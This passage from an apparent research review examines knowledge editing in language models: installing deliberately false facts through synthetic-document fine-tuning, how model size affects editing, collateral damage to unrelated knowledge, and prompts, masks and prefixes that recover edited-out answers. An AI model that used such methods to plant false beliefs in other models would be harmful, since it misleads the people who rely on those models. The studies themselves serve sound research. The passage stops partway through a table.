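Training installed most of the facts, but scores on the last and strictest test fell as the facts became less plausible. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku used the inverse cube law to solve a physics problem, then labelled it false when given both descriptions.

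To study the effect of model size, Wang and colleagues used only the four egregiously false claims. They trained three Claude models of increasing capability (Claude 3 Haiku, Claude 3.5 Haiku and the newer version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet) and found that belief in the false claims stayed roughly constant across them. They repeated the experiment with OpenAI's GPT models and with a series of models that had the same architecture and training text and differed only in size. In every series, scores on the two tests that presented both versions were flat or rose with size.

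This result is evidence against the idea that false facts are harder to install in larger models. Where the scores rose, the facts were installed slightly less well in smaller models. This is the best comparison of installation across sizes because the model series is controlled, so differences in training text can't explain the result.

However, four facts are a small sample, and they were probably not equally hard. One was the false dwarf planet, and the later probe experiment on Llama-3 models suggested that the 3- and 8-billion-parameter versions had never represented that claim as false. Anthropic and OpenAI also don't publish the sizes of these Claude and GPT models, so these models' results can't show whether there is a threshold at, say, 3 billion parameters.

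The scoring could also have missed models that settled on a third answer. On open questions, the judge decided whether a reply was closer to the true version or the false one, so such a model would still have counted towards one of them. More documents increased belief in every model Wang and colleagues tried, so differences between sizes might appear with less training, even if 40,000 documents are enough to hide them.

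In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) used the same kind of training on a 70-billion-parameter model and found that facts contradicting basic world knowledge remained brittle even at that size.

### Do small models change faster?

Luo, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *KnowledgeSmith*, reached a more mixed conclusion. They tested 13 models with 1 to 123 billion parameters, using the editing method AlphaEdit and the unlearning method ReLearn, which they set up to steer models towards the new fact. GPT-4o generated a hierarchy of topics in biology, economics, history and physics, from broad concepts to specific facts. The researchers gave each method between 1 and 10,000 training examples and checked the results with four-option questions.

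Luo and colleagues compared LLaMA-3 models with 1, 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters. They report that the smaller models changed after only a few examples but were unstable and lost more of the knowledge they should have kept. The larger models needed more data before an update took effect but preserved other knowledge better. This would fit both the intuition that small models are easier to change and the intuition that they are harder to change without losing other knowledge.

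The scores are too low to support much of a conclusion about model size. Guessing on a four-option question gives 25%. In the charts that compare sizes, scores range from about 20% to 35% for editing and from about 16% to 23% for unlearning, so every size did worse than guessing after unlearning. At these levels, a difference between models may reflect a preference for certain answer letters as much as any learning of the new fact. According to the study, edits to the most specific facts can also reach near-perfect accuracy, but the corresponding chart covers only 20% to 23.5%.

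Scores below chance would be interesting if the study separated the wrong answers, but accuracy alone can't distinguish resistance from disruption.

Stability also did not improve steadily with size. Luo and colleagues note that editing was especially harmful to performance on unrelated subjects in mid-sized models. This harm was smaller in larger models but did not disappear.

### Loss of other abilities

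The claim that large models cope better with editing comes mainly from work on general ability. In *Should We Really Edit Language Models?*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) made up to 100 edits, one after another, in six Pythia models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters. They then gave the models standard tests of general knowledge, arithmetic and reasoning, but did not measure whether the edits had worked.

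Scores fell more slowly in larger models after ROME edits. The damage from MEMIT edits didn't depend on model size, and Li and colleagues say the same of PMET, a related method. Their main finding, that larger models suffer fewer side effects, therefore holds for ROME but not for editing in general.

The ROME result is better evidence that small models break down sooner under repeated edits than that they forget more facts. The unedited Pythia models scored only around 25% on MMLU, about what guessing would give on a four-option exam, so they had little knowledge to lose on this test. A score well below that after editing suggests that the model had stopped giving valid answers at all.

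Limited capacity should matter most when a model receives many edits. *Massive Editing for Large Language Models Based on Dynamic Weight Generation* (2025) compared existing methods after 10,000 edits and found them much less successful on Phi-2, which has 2.7 billion parameters, than on GPT-J and Llama-3, both on the edited questions and on reworded ones. The paper attributes this to Phi-2's smaller capacity. That is plausible, but Phi-2 also comes from a different family and was trained on different text, much of it synthetic, and these explanations can't be separated using one small model. Larger size doesn't reliably protect a model from conflicting edits either, since Clemente and colleagues found damage in every model they tested, from GPT-2 Small to GPT-J.

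### When the 2-billion-parameter model does better

Comparing models by size can be misleading, as Cheng and colleagues' results with hypernetwork adapters show. The table gives results for three models on all 194 of the study's conflict questions. The last column gives results after they amplified the adapter's strongest layers, by a factor of 1.75 for Gemma and Mistral and 3 for Qwen.

| Model | Hypernetwork's training steps | Novel facts, plain adapter (%) | Conflicts, plain adapter (%) | Conflicts, boosted (%) |
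|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | 80,000 | 96.7 | 53.1 | 69.6 |
| Qwen-4B | 20,000 | 95.9 | 35.6 | 74.7 |
| Mistral-7B | 20,000 | 87.8 | 55.8 | 71.1 |

With the plain adapter, the 4-billion-parameter model did 17.5 points worse than the 2-billion-parameter one, a gap that is unlikely to be due to sampling chance. Size would appear to help in a test of only Qwen and Mistral, but to hurt in a test of only Gemma and Qwen.

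Qwen's adapter was much weaker. In its strongest layers, the product of the two LoRA matrices' norms was about 0.27, compared with about 1.0 for Gemma. Boosting raised Qwen's score to the highest of the three but lowered its score on novel facts by 2 points. Qwen could evidently produce the new answers, so its poor score with the plain adapter is weak evidence of how much a model of that size can learn.

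Cheng and colleagues attribute the gap to the shorter training of Qwen's hypernetwork. That can't be the whole explanation, because Mistral's hypernetwork also trained for 20,000 steps and Mistral scored highest of the three with the plain adapter. The adapter norms don't fully explain the gap either. Tripling Qwen's adapter raises its norm to about 0.81, still below Gemma's unboosted 1.0. Yet Qwen then gave the new answer on 74.7% of the conflict questions, compared with Gemma's 53.1%. A change of a given size may move the logits further in Qwen, or Qwen may have had smaller prior margins on these questions. The larger scaling factor was also calibrated on the same benchmark, so 74.7% may slightly overstate its effect.

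### What else changes with size

| Comparison | What it measured | What differed besides size |
|---|---|---|
| Meng and colleagues, GPT-2 and GPT-J | New answer and similar subjects | Prior margin, and for GPT-J also the training text |
| Wang and colleagues, Claude and GPT models | New fact | Probably training text, architecture and later training |
| Wang and colleagues, controlled series | New fact | Possibly how firmly each model held the true fact |
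| Luo and colleagues, LLaMA-3 | New fact and other knowledge | Training method, since Meta made the two smallest models partly by distillation from larger ones |
| Li and colleagues, Pythia | Other abilities only | Ability before the edits |
| *Massive Editing for Large Language Models Based on Dynamic Weight Generation* | New answers and other knowledge | Model family and training text |
| Cheng and colleagues | New answer | Model family, adapter strength and probably prior margin |

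The prior margin is the hardest of these to avoid. The probe readings on the false baking instructions showed that a larger model can end up less convinced mainly because it started further from the false claim. Comparing only the final scores would make the larger model look harder to teach.

Training settings cause a similar problem, because a learning rate that suits one model may be too high or too low for another. In Meng and colleagues' study, ordinary fine-tuning of one layer reduced accuracy on similar subjects from 78.1% to 40.4% in GPT-2 XL and from 83.0% to 10.3% in GPT-J, so the larger model, GPT-J, appeared to lose far more accuracy. With a limit on how far each weight could move, accuracy fell to 70.3% in GPT-2 XL and 78.6% in GPT-J, and the larger model appeared to lose less.

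Neither comparison isolates the effect of size, because the fine-tuning settings also differed between the models. Meng and colleagues used the same learning rate for ordinary fine-tuning in both models, but they edited layer 1 of GPT-2 XL and layer 21 of GPT-J. In the restricted version, the limit on weight changes was ten times tighter for GPT-J. They had tuned these settings separately for each model, which is reasonable when the aim is to give each method a fair chance.

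None of these studies varies model size while holding entrenchment fixed. Wang and colleagues' controlled series uses the same training text for every model size, but a larger model may learn a fact more firmly from the same number of examples.

In *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally*, Krishnan, Reddy and Mosbach (2025) had more control over what their models learned, though they studied removing facts instead of replacing them. They trained four GPT-2 models, with 20 to 210 million parameters, on the same 10,000 invented biographies. A sixth of the people appeared ten times as often as the rest. The researchers then used gradient ascent and other methods to make the models stop answering questions about details such as a person's employer.

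In the smallest model, accuracy on the unlearned questions dropped below 20%. But the model could often still give the right employer when prompted with the start of a biography, and its accuracy there was about 20 points higher for frequently mentioned people. Frequently mentioned facts survived better at every model size. Under gradient ascent, larger models more completely stopped answering the questions but retained more of the biographies.

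This result gives some support to the intuition that larger models retain old facts more firmly, at least when the amount of exposure is the same. It doesn't show whether they would be slower to learn a new answer, because the training didn't include one. The facts may also have been more entrenched in the larger models before unlearning began, which would explain the result.

Training models entirely on synthetic data, as Iofinova and Alistarh did at a single size, could separate the two. Researchers could train models of several sizes on the same artificial facts, measure each fact's prior margin in each model, and edit only facts with matching margins. They would need to tune the strength of the edit separately at each size and write each fact in many forms, so that they could count old, new and rival answers on wordings left out of the edit. They could run one version that teaches every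 model the same number of facts, which leaves larger models with more spare capacity, and another that teaches larger models more facts so that every model uses the same share of its capacity. Comparing these versions would show whether any advantage of large models comes from size itself or from spare capacity.

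## What happens to the model's other knowledge?

After fine-tuning on new facts, a model usually gets some other questions wrong that it used to answer correctly. The loss ranges from a few percentage points to most of the facts tested. It tends to be larger when the new facts contradict old ones or resemble the facts being tested.

An edit should sometimes change the model's other answers. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) gives the example of an edit that changes the US president from Biden to Trump. The model's answer about the First Lady should also change, while its answers about the country's capital and currency should stay the same. Only changes to answers that should have stayed the same count as collateral damage. These answers may concern neighbouring facts, which share a subject, an answer or a type of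 question with the edit, or unrelated facts, which share none of these.

### How an edit reaches a fact it never mentions

Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, explain collateral damage with a simplified memory, much like the lookup table behind ROME. Each subject has a key vector k, each answer has an output vector u, and a single matrix links them. One training step on a new fact with subject j and answer a changes the logit of any answer y for another subject h by

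Δℓ(y | h) = η · (u_y · (u_a − ū)) · (k_j · k_h)

Here η is the step size and ū is the average of the output vectors, weighted by the model's current prediction for subject j. The last factor is the overlap between the two keys. If a model learns that the invented city of Bergadena is in Greece, it also becomes more likely to answer "Greece" for Milan, because it represents both names as cities.

When the model already gives the old answer a probability of 90%, ū lies close to that answer's output vector, so a step on a conflicting fact should also lower the old answer's probability for every other subject with an overlapping key. For example, an edit that replaces Meta with Google as the developer of PyTorch would make Meta a less likely answer for other software too. With a novel fact, the model's prediction is usually spread over many answers, so the decrease is divided among them. This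 follows from the formula, but Kaplan and colleagues tested only novel facts.

Over many training steps, the risk that the model forgets the fact about h increases as this ratio falls:

m / (η √(S/d))

In this ratio, m is the correct answer's lead over its closest competitor, S is the sum of the squared overlaps with all the new subjects, and d is the number of dimensions. A strongly held fact should therefore survive better. Kaplan and colleagues found this in Llama-3.1-8B. After training on novel facts, accuracy fell by 11 to 12 points on facts the model had answered correctly under every prompt, and from about 63% to 45% on facts it had answered correctly under only some prompts. The entrenchment that makes a fact hard to edit also seems to protect it when the model learns other facts.

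### Damage to neighbouring facts

The weight update for one fact can overlap heavily with the updates for other facts that answer the same type of question. Sondej and Yang (2025), in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, computed the update that would make Llama-3.2-1B unlearn "The capital of France is Paris" and compared it with the updates for other statements. By this measure, the update would weaken "The capital of Spain is Madrid" 84% as much as it would weaken the fact about France.

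The 84% is a cosine similarity between two weight updates. It predicts the effect of a small step and does not mean that the model lost 84% of its ability to name Madrid. More distant facts, such as what salt and diamond contain, scored about 7% to 10%. The French fact scored 54% in German, 48% in Spanish, 16% in Russian and 4% in Portuguese. The update therefore overlapped more with a different fact in the same sentence pattern than with the same fact in another language. Sondej and Yang explain that most of the model's internal activity just before the answer reflects the general form of the sentence, and little of it is specific to France.

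This was unlearning, which installs no new answer. A conflicting edit also makes the old answer less likely, so it could spread to other knowledge in the same way, but its effect on Madrid would also depend on the new answer.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating*, measured how far the damage from a false edit spreads. They built a graph of 432,562 facts about 100,015 entities, checked against Wikidata, in which two facts are neighbours if they share an entity. They then used LoRA to install false facts, such as Lyon being the capital of France, in four models with 2 to 31 billion parameters. Each edit used 150 questions about the false fact and 500 others meant to protect the model's other knowledge. Afterwards they retested facts one to five links away that the model had previously got right, and called the share it now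 got wrong the flip rate.

Across about 139,000 pairs of an edit and a retested fact, Qwen3.5-9B had the highest flip rate, at 52.4%. The rate was 37.7% for Qwen3.5-2B (the smallest model), 33.6% for Qwen3.6-27B and 21.3% for Gemma-4-31B.

Zhang and colleagues make two claims about popularity, which they measure by how many facts in the graph share the same answer. The better supported claim is that facts with popular answers are more likely to flip, which held in all four models. This need not contradict the finding that strongly held facts survive better, because popularity describes the answer, not how strongly the model holds the fact. Many questions have the answer "United States", and a model may hold any one of those facts only weakly. A model that defaults to "United States" when its confidence is low will also be right fairly often, and the test would count those lucky guesses as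 known facts, which would flip easily. The study did not test this possible explanation.

The other claim, that updates to popular facts spread more errors, is doubtful. Zhang and colleagues report that the pattern was clearest on Qwen3.5-9B and noisier on the other models. But in a test of 30 edits to that model, the average flip rate was 80.5% after edits to popular facts, 77.1% after edits to facts of average popularity and 85.1% after edits to rare facts. With ten edits in each group, these differences could easily be due to chance, and they don't support the claim.

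In those 30 edits, the flip rate was 93.9% for facts one link away and 74.6% for facts five links away. Zhang and colleagues included 50 unrelated questions to detect a general collapse, but the flip rate should have fallen more with distance if errors had spread along the graph, which suggests that much of the damage on this model had little to do with distance from the edit. The scoring may also have raised the flip rate, because a reply counted as correct only if it exactly matched the expected answer or a listed alias, so an edit that changed the style of the model's answers would have caused flips too.

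### Damage to unrelated facts

*In Praise of Stubbornness* reports the largest contrast between the effects of learning novel and conflicting facts. Clemente and colleagues first trained GPT-2 Small on 2,000 facts. After the model learned 1,000 novel facts by full fine-tuning, it still answered about 93% of the original 2,000 correctly. In the conflicting condition, the model learned the original 2,000 facts and another 1,000, and then 1,000 facts that contradicted the second batch. Afterward, it answered only 18.2% of the original 2,000 correctly, although none of the new facts concerned them.

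The conflicting facts needed twice as many passes, but that alone could hardly explain a loss of about 80 points instead of about 7. At fixed settings, LoRA learned the conflicting facts poorly and did the same damage. This resembles Ngugi's direct LoRA run, where the model got about 80% of the control questions wrong.

Clemente and colleagues also tried to limit the damage by updating only some of the model's neurons (here, the output units of its weight matrices). They classified neurons by the size of their gradients during earlier training, treating those with small gradients as little used ("plastic") and those with large gradients as heavily used ("stubborn"). The table shows the results for conflicting facts, with accuracy on the old, unrelated facts first in each cell, followed by accuracy on the new ones.

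| Method (old % / new %) | 10 conflicting facts | 100 conflicting facts | 1,000 conflicting facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 10.7 / 100.0 | 23.8 / 99.8 | 18.2 / 99.1 |
| 8,000 neurons with the largest gradients on the new facts | 59.6 / 98.8 | 54.2 / 96.9 | 19.9 / 99.6 |
| 8,000 little-used neurons | 90.9 / 2.0 | 43.3 / 5.9 | 21.8 / 28.3 |
| ROME | 89.1 / 24.0 | 43.1 / 30.0 | 15.2 / 16.0 |
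| MEMIT | 96.2 / 0.0 | 97.6 / 0.4 | 60.5 / 19.8 |

Updating little-used neurons worked well for novel facts, and the model kept over 98% of the old facts. However, updating randomly chosen neurons worked about as well, so the benefit may have come from changing fewer neurons rather than from choosing idle ones. The approach failed for conflicting facts. With 100 conflicting facts, the model learned only 5.9% of the new answers and lost more than half of the unrelated knowledge. With 1,000 conflicting facts and 20,000 little-used neurons, it learned 99.6% of the new answers but kept only 7.7% of the old facts, fewer than under full fine-tuning.

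The comparison with ROME and MEMIT is weaker evidence about those methods than it seems. MEMIT preserved nearly everything at 10 and 100 facts because it installed almost nothing. Both methods installed nearly all of the single edits that Ma and colleagues tried on Llama-2-7B-chat, so a success rate of zero on ten edits probably reflects unsuitable settings for this small, already fine-tuned model. ROME's decline from 89.1% to 15.2% is more believable, since other studies have found that repeated ROME edits degrade a model.

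Clemente and colleagues report that small models lost up to 80% of unrelated knowledge after training on only 10 to 100 conflicting facts. Under full fine-tuning, ten facts did at least as much damage as a thousand, which is odd if contradiction itself causes the harm. Training hard on ten sentences may damage a small model whatever the sentences contain. The comparison with novel facts used 1,000 of them, so it can't show whether this is the cause.

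The pattern also appeared in larger models. GPT-2 XL, with 1.5 billion parameters, retained old facts even better than GPT-2 Small when trained on novel facts, but it lost many of them when trained on conflicting facts, even in runs where it failed to learn the new answers. GPT-J, with 6 billion parameters, showed the same tendency. The 2,000 tracked facts are a much smaller share of what a larger model knows, so a model could score well on them and still have lost other knowledge.

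A more serious limitation is that, in the main experiments, the model had learned the contradicted facts by fine-tuning shortly before, in the same way as the 2,000 facts used to measure the damage. Both sets may have depended on the same recent weight changes, so training that reversed one set could have undone the other. The experiments therefore show that contradicting recently taught facts can destroy other recently taught facts, but not how much pre-trained knowledge would survive or how hard it would be to replace a fact that appeared thousands of times in the pretraining data.

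The training also included no old facts to protect the model's other knowledge. Iofinova and Alistarh mixed in old facts, and their 31-million-parameter model learned a conflicting fact while keeping most of its other knowledge.

Zhang and colleagues tested how training on false facts affects what a model learned in pre-training. They trained models on batches of 100 false facts from CounterFact and from a second benchmark, MQuAKE-CF, then retested questions that the original model had answered correctly and that shared no entity with the updates. After the CounterFact batch, Qwen3.5-9B got 89.9% of these unrelated questions wrong and Gemma-4-31B got 76.5% wrong, so losses this large are not limited to old GPT models or to freshly taught facts. But after the MQuAKE-CF batch, Gemma got only 9.3% wrong. Both batches contradict true facts, so something other than contradiction must explain the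 difference. The study did not test a matching batch of novel facts.

One practical suggestion is to detect conflicts before training. Clemente and colleagues trained simple classifiers to distinguish familiar, novel and conflicting facts. On a pre-trained model, the classifiers reached 94.7% accuracy using its activations and gradients, and 98.3% using only its output probabilities. Real conflicts would probably be harder to spot, because the novel facts in this test had conspicuous invented names, such as the Floating Academia of Zephyria.

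### Is the model running out of room?

A model with no spare capacity has to overwrite something to learn. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, tested this with small transformers trained on English and Spanish and then fine-tuned on Spanish alone. To prevent forgetting, they had the model generate text before fine-tuning, then penalised changes in its predictions on that text. This nearly eliminated forgetting in models with spare capacity, but a model trained almost to capacity still had to give up some old knowledge to learn new material.

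Marek and colleagues also found that a low learning rate reduces forgetting but requires many more steps. Clemente and colleagues used a rate of 5 × 10⁻⁴ for GPT-2 Small, ten times the rate that Kaplan and colleagues used for a larger model. This higher rate may have contributed to the losses.

Limited capacity is a poor explanation for why conflicting facts are especially harmful, though it could matter for small models trained on a great deal of text. A novel fact needs new storage, while a conflicting one can reuse the space of the answer it replaces. If capacity were the problem, novel facts should do more damage than conflicting ones, but Clemente and colleagues found the reverse.

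### Interference among similar names

Kaplan and colleagues tested whether interference or limited capacity better explains why models forget facts. They first fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B on 8,000 facts it already knew and 8,000 it didn't. Accuracy on other known facts rose to 93% as the model learned the question format, then fell to 78% as it learned the unknown facts. When the training set contained only known facts, accuracy stayed near 96%, so the loss came from the new facts rather than from fine-tuning itself.

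In the main experiment, every new fact placed an invented location in a real country. Some locations had names built from pieces of real ones (Bergadena combines Bergamo and Pasadena), and others had random labels such as Loc_fcfb46ee. The model learned all of the facts in both conditions. With a million facts, its accuracy on real locations fell by 39 points when the new names were city-like and by at most 4 points when they were random labels.

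The damage also rose with resemblance. Kaplan and colleagues made two intermediate sets by replacing one or two pieces of each city-like name with random ones, and trained on 10,000 facts from each.

| Type of name | Similarity to real cities before training (cosine) | Accuracy lost (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random label | 0.45 | 2.1 |
| Two pieces replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 |
| One piece replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 |
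| City-like name | 0.71 | 10.3 |

Changing the answers made little difference. With a million facts, the loss was 38 to 41 points for city-like names and 4 points for random labels, whether the answers were real countries, invented countries or random labels.

This is strong evidence that resemblance between subjects drives the damage from novel facts. It is weaker evidence against the capacity explanation in general, because the model was probably never close to full. Choosing one of about 200 countries takes less than 8 bits, so recording a million answers takes roughly 8 million bits, and the model has 1.5 billion weights.

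Kaplan and colleagues reduced the damage with self-distillation, which penalises changes in the model's output probabilities relative to a frozen copy from early in training. Final accuracy on the other known facts was 90.8%, compared with 78.0% under ordinary fine-tuning, and the model still learned 93.4% of the new facts. Penalising changes to the weights helped much less, with accuracy of at most 82.6%, and LoRA reached 83.4%. Training only the attention blocks kept accuracy at 93.1%, but the model then learned just 1% of the new facts.

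Zhang and colleagues found almost no correlation between flips and how similar two entities' names were. This does not necessarily contradict the interference account, because they compared spelling, whereas Kaplan and colleagues compared the model's internal representations, which can be similar even for two cities with quite different names. The flip rate was higher when names were nearly identical (63.5%, compared with about 35% for most pairs), but these pairs made up less than 1% of the total.

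### A shift that hides many facts at once

Some of the lost answers may still be in the model. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting Is Not Catastrophic*, trained a transformer on two sets of invented biographies, A and B, whose answers came from separate halves of a list, such as two different groups of cities. They then fine-tuned the model on new people whose answers all came from B's half. Recall of A collapsed before the model had learned the new facts. It then partly recovered, although A never reappeared in training, and finally declined slowly. When the new answers came from both halves, recall of A only declined slowly.

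The collapse works as follows. All the questions have a similar form, so their keys share a common part. Early in training, the errors on the new facts also agree, because every one of them calls for more weight on B's half of the answers. The update therefore moves the internal states of all the facts in the same direction, approximately at the rate

dh/dt = −α δ̄

where α is the strength of the common part and δ̄ is the average error gradient over the new facts. The facts in A keep their positions relative to each other, but answers from B's half now outscore theirs.

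The recovery depends on normalisation, which rescales each internal state to a fixed length. As the common shift grows, it takes up more of that length and leaves less for the part that identifies the individual fact. This does no harm while the model still gets the new facts wrong. Once the model starts to learn them individually, the shift interferes with that learning, and further training removes it. The slow decline comes from small changes specific to each fact, which accumulate and don't reverse.

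To check this, Palit and colleagues subtracted the average change in logits from all the answers about A, and the collapse disappeared. They also tested OLMo 2 1B, a pre-trained model, on facts from CounterFact that it had answered correctly. These old facts collapsed and recovered as before when the model was trained on invented people with randomly assigned employers and cities, but they never recovered when it was trained on the manufacturers of real products. A product's type helps predict its maker, so the shift remained useful and training did not remove it.

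Even then, most of the old facts had survived. Palit and colleagues restored most of the lost answers by removing the largest single component of the change to each weight matrix. Removing a random component of the same size had no effect. The repair also lowered recall of the new facts, but it left recall of the old facts higher than training had at the same accuracy on the new ones.

The shared shift and the interference account are compatible. Kaplan and colleagues found that the representations of real cities had moved relative to one another, which looks like the slow, lasting part of the damage. They also saw no recovery, which would be expected if their real-world facts had regularities that kept the shift useful, as the products did.

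Neither study trained a model on conflicting facts, and the evidence for recovery in a pre-trained model comes only from OLMo 2 1B. The losses Clemente and colleagues reported could be mostly a shared shift, since a large batch of corrections in the same format might well push every answer the same way. Removing the largest component of the update after a conflicting edit would show how many unrelated facts the model had retained.

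## Is the old fact erased or only hidden?

After an edit by ROME or a similar method, the old fact usually seems hidden rather than erased. Researchers can undo many such edits without knowing what the model said before. But most of this evidence comes from edits that worked, and much of it shows only that the model's original output returned, which was not always correct.

### Three meanings of "erased"

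A claim that an edit erased a fact could mean any of three things, and they need different evidence.

| Claim | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| The model doesn't give the old answer by default | The old answer is absent from replies to the trained question and ordinary rewordings | The old answer appears in those replies |
| No prompt can draw the old answer out | A wide search for such a prompt fails | One prompt succeeds without supplying the answer |
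| The weights no longer carry the fact | Recovery methods do no better than on a model that never learned the fact | A method recovers the fact without supplying it |

Ngugi's "soft forgetting" on Phi-3-mini meets the first standard but not the second. The second and third claims are hard to establish because a failed search may only mean that nobody tried the right method. They are easier to refute, but a recovered answer counts as evidence only if it came from the model rather than the prompt. A prompt that mentions France can lead a model to say "France" about someone it knows nothing about.

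### Prompts that bring the old answer back

Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing*, edited models with 7, 8 and 14 billion parameters and then placed one of three texts before the trained prompt. The texts were a short Wikipedia summary about the old answer, the old answer repeated several times, and a question containing the old fact, such as "Is Joe Biden the President of the U.S.?" The table shows how often Llama-3-8B-Instruct then returned to the old answer on CounterFact edits.

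| Text before the prompt | Fine-tuning (%) | ROME (%) | MEMIT (%) | AlphaEdit (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia summary | 49 | 55 | 53 | 73 |
| Old answer repeated | 31 | 62 | 40 | 68 |
| Question containing the old fact | 29 | 38 | 37 | 35 |

These percentages overstate how often edits fail in this way, because Xie and colleagues built the test from cases in which the old answer had already come back after an edit with ROME, MEMIT or MEND, a hypernetwork method.

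The texts also name the old answer, so the model could just be copying it. Copying could account for a good part of the percentages in this table, but it can't explain every reversion, because some of Ma and colleagues' edits reverted after passages that left out the old answer.

Xie and colleagues ran the edited model with and without the added text to see how the text works. They then copied the residual stream, the internal state that every layer reads and adds to, from the run with the text into the run without it, one layer at a time. Copying the state at the subject's last token had the largest effect in early layers, where it made the new answer less likely. Copying it at the prompt's last token had the largest effect in later layers, where the old answer became more likely than the new one.

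They also used the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to an earlier layer to see which answer scores highest there. At the subject, the old answer scored below the new one throughout the early layers. The added text therefore seems to weaken the new answer there without strengthening the old one. The old answer is introduced later by a few attention heads, the separate units of an attention block.

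Switching off those heads in Llama-3-8B after ROME edits lowered the old answer's average probability from 57% to 36%. The new answer's average probability rose only from 16% to 21%, and most of the lost probability went to other answers. The old answer stayed more probable than the new one in all six combinations of model and editing method, so those heads cause only part of the reversion.

Attention heads can also copy words from earlier in a prompt, so this doesn't show that these heads retrieve the old answer from memory. A text about a third politician would help distinguish copying from retrieval. If the same heads promoted that politician, they would be copying.

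### Deleting weights to undo an edit

Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026), in *One Mask to Rule Them All*, looked for a single set of weights whose removal would undo many different edits. They trained a mask K, a grid of ones and zeros with the same dimensions as the edited matrix Ŵ, and replaced that matrix with

Ŵ ⊙ K

where a zero deletes a weight and a one keeps it. Training rewarded the mask for making the old answer more probable than the new one, for deleting few weights, and for keeping the model's output close to that of the original model.

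The mask for ROME had to work on 3,000 separate edits, and the one for MEMIT on 1,000 edits made together. The table shows how well the masks worked on other edits, 1,700 for ROME and 1,000 for MEMIT.

| Method and model | Weights deleted in the masked layer (%) | Old answer more probable than new (%) | Top prediction matches the original model's (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME, GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion) | 10.0 | 82 | 77 |
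| ROME, LLaMA-3.2 (3 billion) | 10.0 | 79 | 72 |
| ROME, Qwen2.5 (7 billion) | 15.3 | 68 | 66 |
| MEMIT, GPT-2 XL | 4.5 | 74 | 78 |
| MEMIT, LLaMA-3.2 | 8.8 | 78 | 65 |
| MEMIT, Qwen2.5 | 7.9 | 70 | 60 |

Before masking, nearly all these figures were below 8%, so the masks undid most of the edits. The masks also did little harm to ordinary text prediction, and on GPT-2 XL they repaired much of the damage ROME had caused.

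It is less clear how many facts came back. Before any edit, GPT-2 XL gave the old answers an average probability of only 4.5%, so its top prediction was often something else, and matching that prediction does not recover a fact. For LLaMA-3.2, the reported average probability is about 0.0025% for the old answers before editing and 0.02% for the new answers afterwards. Successful edits should make the new answers much more probable than that, so there was probably a scoring problem, such as a missing space before the answer, which could also affect the comparison of old and new answers.

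Holmov and colleagues argue that ROME and MEMIT suppress the old fact by "overattention". In GPT-2 XL, the edited layer's signal for the answer is about 35 times its normal size. Later attention blocks pick up this signal, which overwhelms the old answer. The mask removes the extra attention, while the feed-forward blocks work much as they did in the original model.

This fits the way ROME works. It changes only one matrix, so whatever the other layers hold about the old fact is still there.

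Holmov and colleagues also kept the mask on while ROME made new edits, and the success rate fell from 98% to 38%. They conclude that edits need the masked weights, which is too strong because 38% of edits still work. Deleting any tenth of the layer that ROME edits might also hinder it, and a random mask of the same size would show how much of the drop comes from that.

### Recovering the answer without touching the weights

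Deleting weights produces a different model, so it can't show whether the edited model could still give the old answer itself. Baser, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *The Truth Beneath the Tokens*, left the weights alone and trained a prefix, a set of 16 vectors that go in front of the question in place of ordinary token vectors. They trained it on 1,000 edited CounterFact facts and tested it on 1,000 others, using MEMIT, AlphaEdit and three related methods.

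With the prefix, the edited model's top prediction matched the original model's for 80% of the test facts. The averages were 78% for GPT-2 XL, 79% for GPT-J and 83% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The masking method averaged 73% in the same tests.

A user can't type arbitrary vectors into a chat window, so Baser and colleagues also searched for a prefix of ordinary text tokens. This prefix restored the original prediction for 49% of the test facts. It is the most direct evidence against the claim that no prompt can undo the edit, since anyone could paste in the text once somebody had found it.

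These percentages also overstate how many facts came back. In another test, the unedited GPT-J began its reply with the correct answer for only 19.5% of prompts, and the unedited GPT-2 XL for 14.6%. Unless the two tests used different facts, most of the restored predictions weren't correct old answers. The restored predictions still show that the edit no longer controlled the output.

### Did the methods recover the answers or reconstruct them?

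The mask and the prefix were both trained on examples that included the old answers. They can't have memorised answers missing from those examples, but they could have learned which answers are common for each type of question. The 1,700 ROME test facts have only 204 different old answers. A prefix that made every model output "French" when asked about an actor's mother tongue would sometimes be right, even if the edit had erased the fact completely.

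Holmov and colleagues checked for this with 1,000 ROME edits of ten types that the mask's training didn't include. The old answer beat the new one in 77% of cases on GPT-2 XL, close to the earlier 82%. On LLaMA-3.2, the rate fell from 79% to 59%. In a model with no information about a fact, the old answer might win about half the time, so 59% is weak evidence of recovery.

Baser and colleagues tested prefixes on edits made by methods the prefixes weren't trained on. The prefixes restored the original prediction about 79% of the time, almost as often as on edits made by the method they were trained on. The effect therefore doesn't depend on one editing method, though a prefix that had only learned common answers would transfer equally well.

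In their other control, Baser and colleagues gave the prefix to unedited models, and the share of correct replies, as judged by another language model, rose from 35.8% to 55.1%. This result is harder to reconcile with the claim that the prefix only uncovers what the edit hid. The share of replies that began with the correct answer rose even more, from 21.1% to 50.9%, so the prefix works partly by making the model answer at once. The rest of the gain could come from knowledge that ordinary prompts fail to reach, or from better guessing. Baser and colleagues caution that recovering an answer doesn't show that the knowledge is intact inside the model.

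The strongest evidence against reconstruction comes from a method that involves no training. Any matrix can be written as a sum of rank-one pieces, ordered from largest to smallest (its singular value decomposition). Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, reasoned that an edit would be concentrated in the largest pieces because it has to dominate the output. They deleted up to 15 of the largest pieces from matrices that ROME had edited, without using the original weights or any information about the edits.

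The table shows the results for 310 single edits. The last column is 100 minus the other two.

| Model | Original output returns (%) | New answer remains (%) | Neither (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
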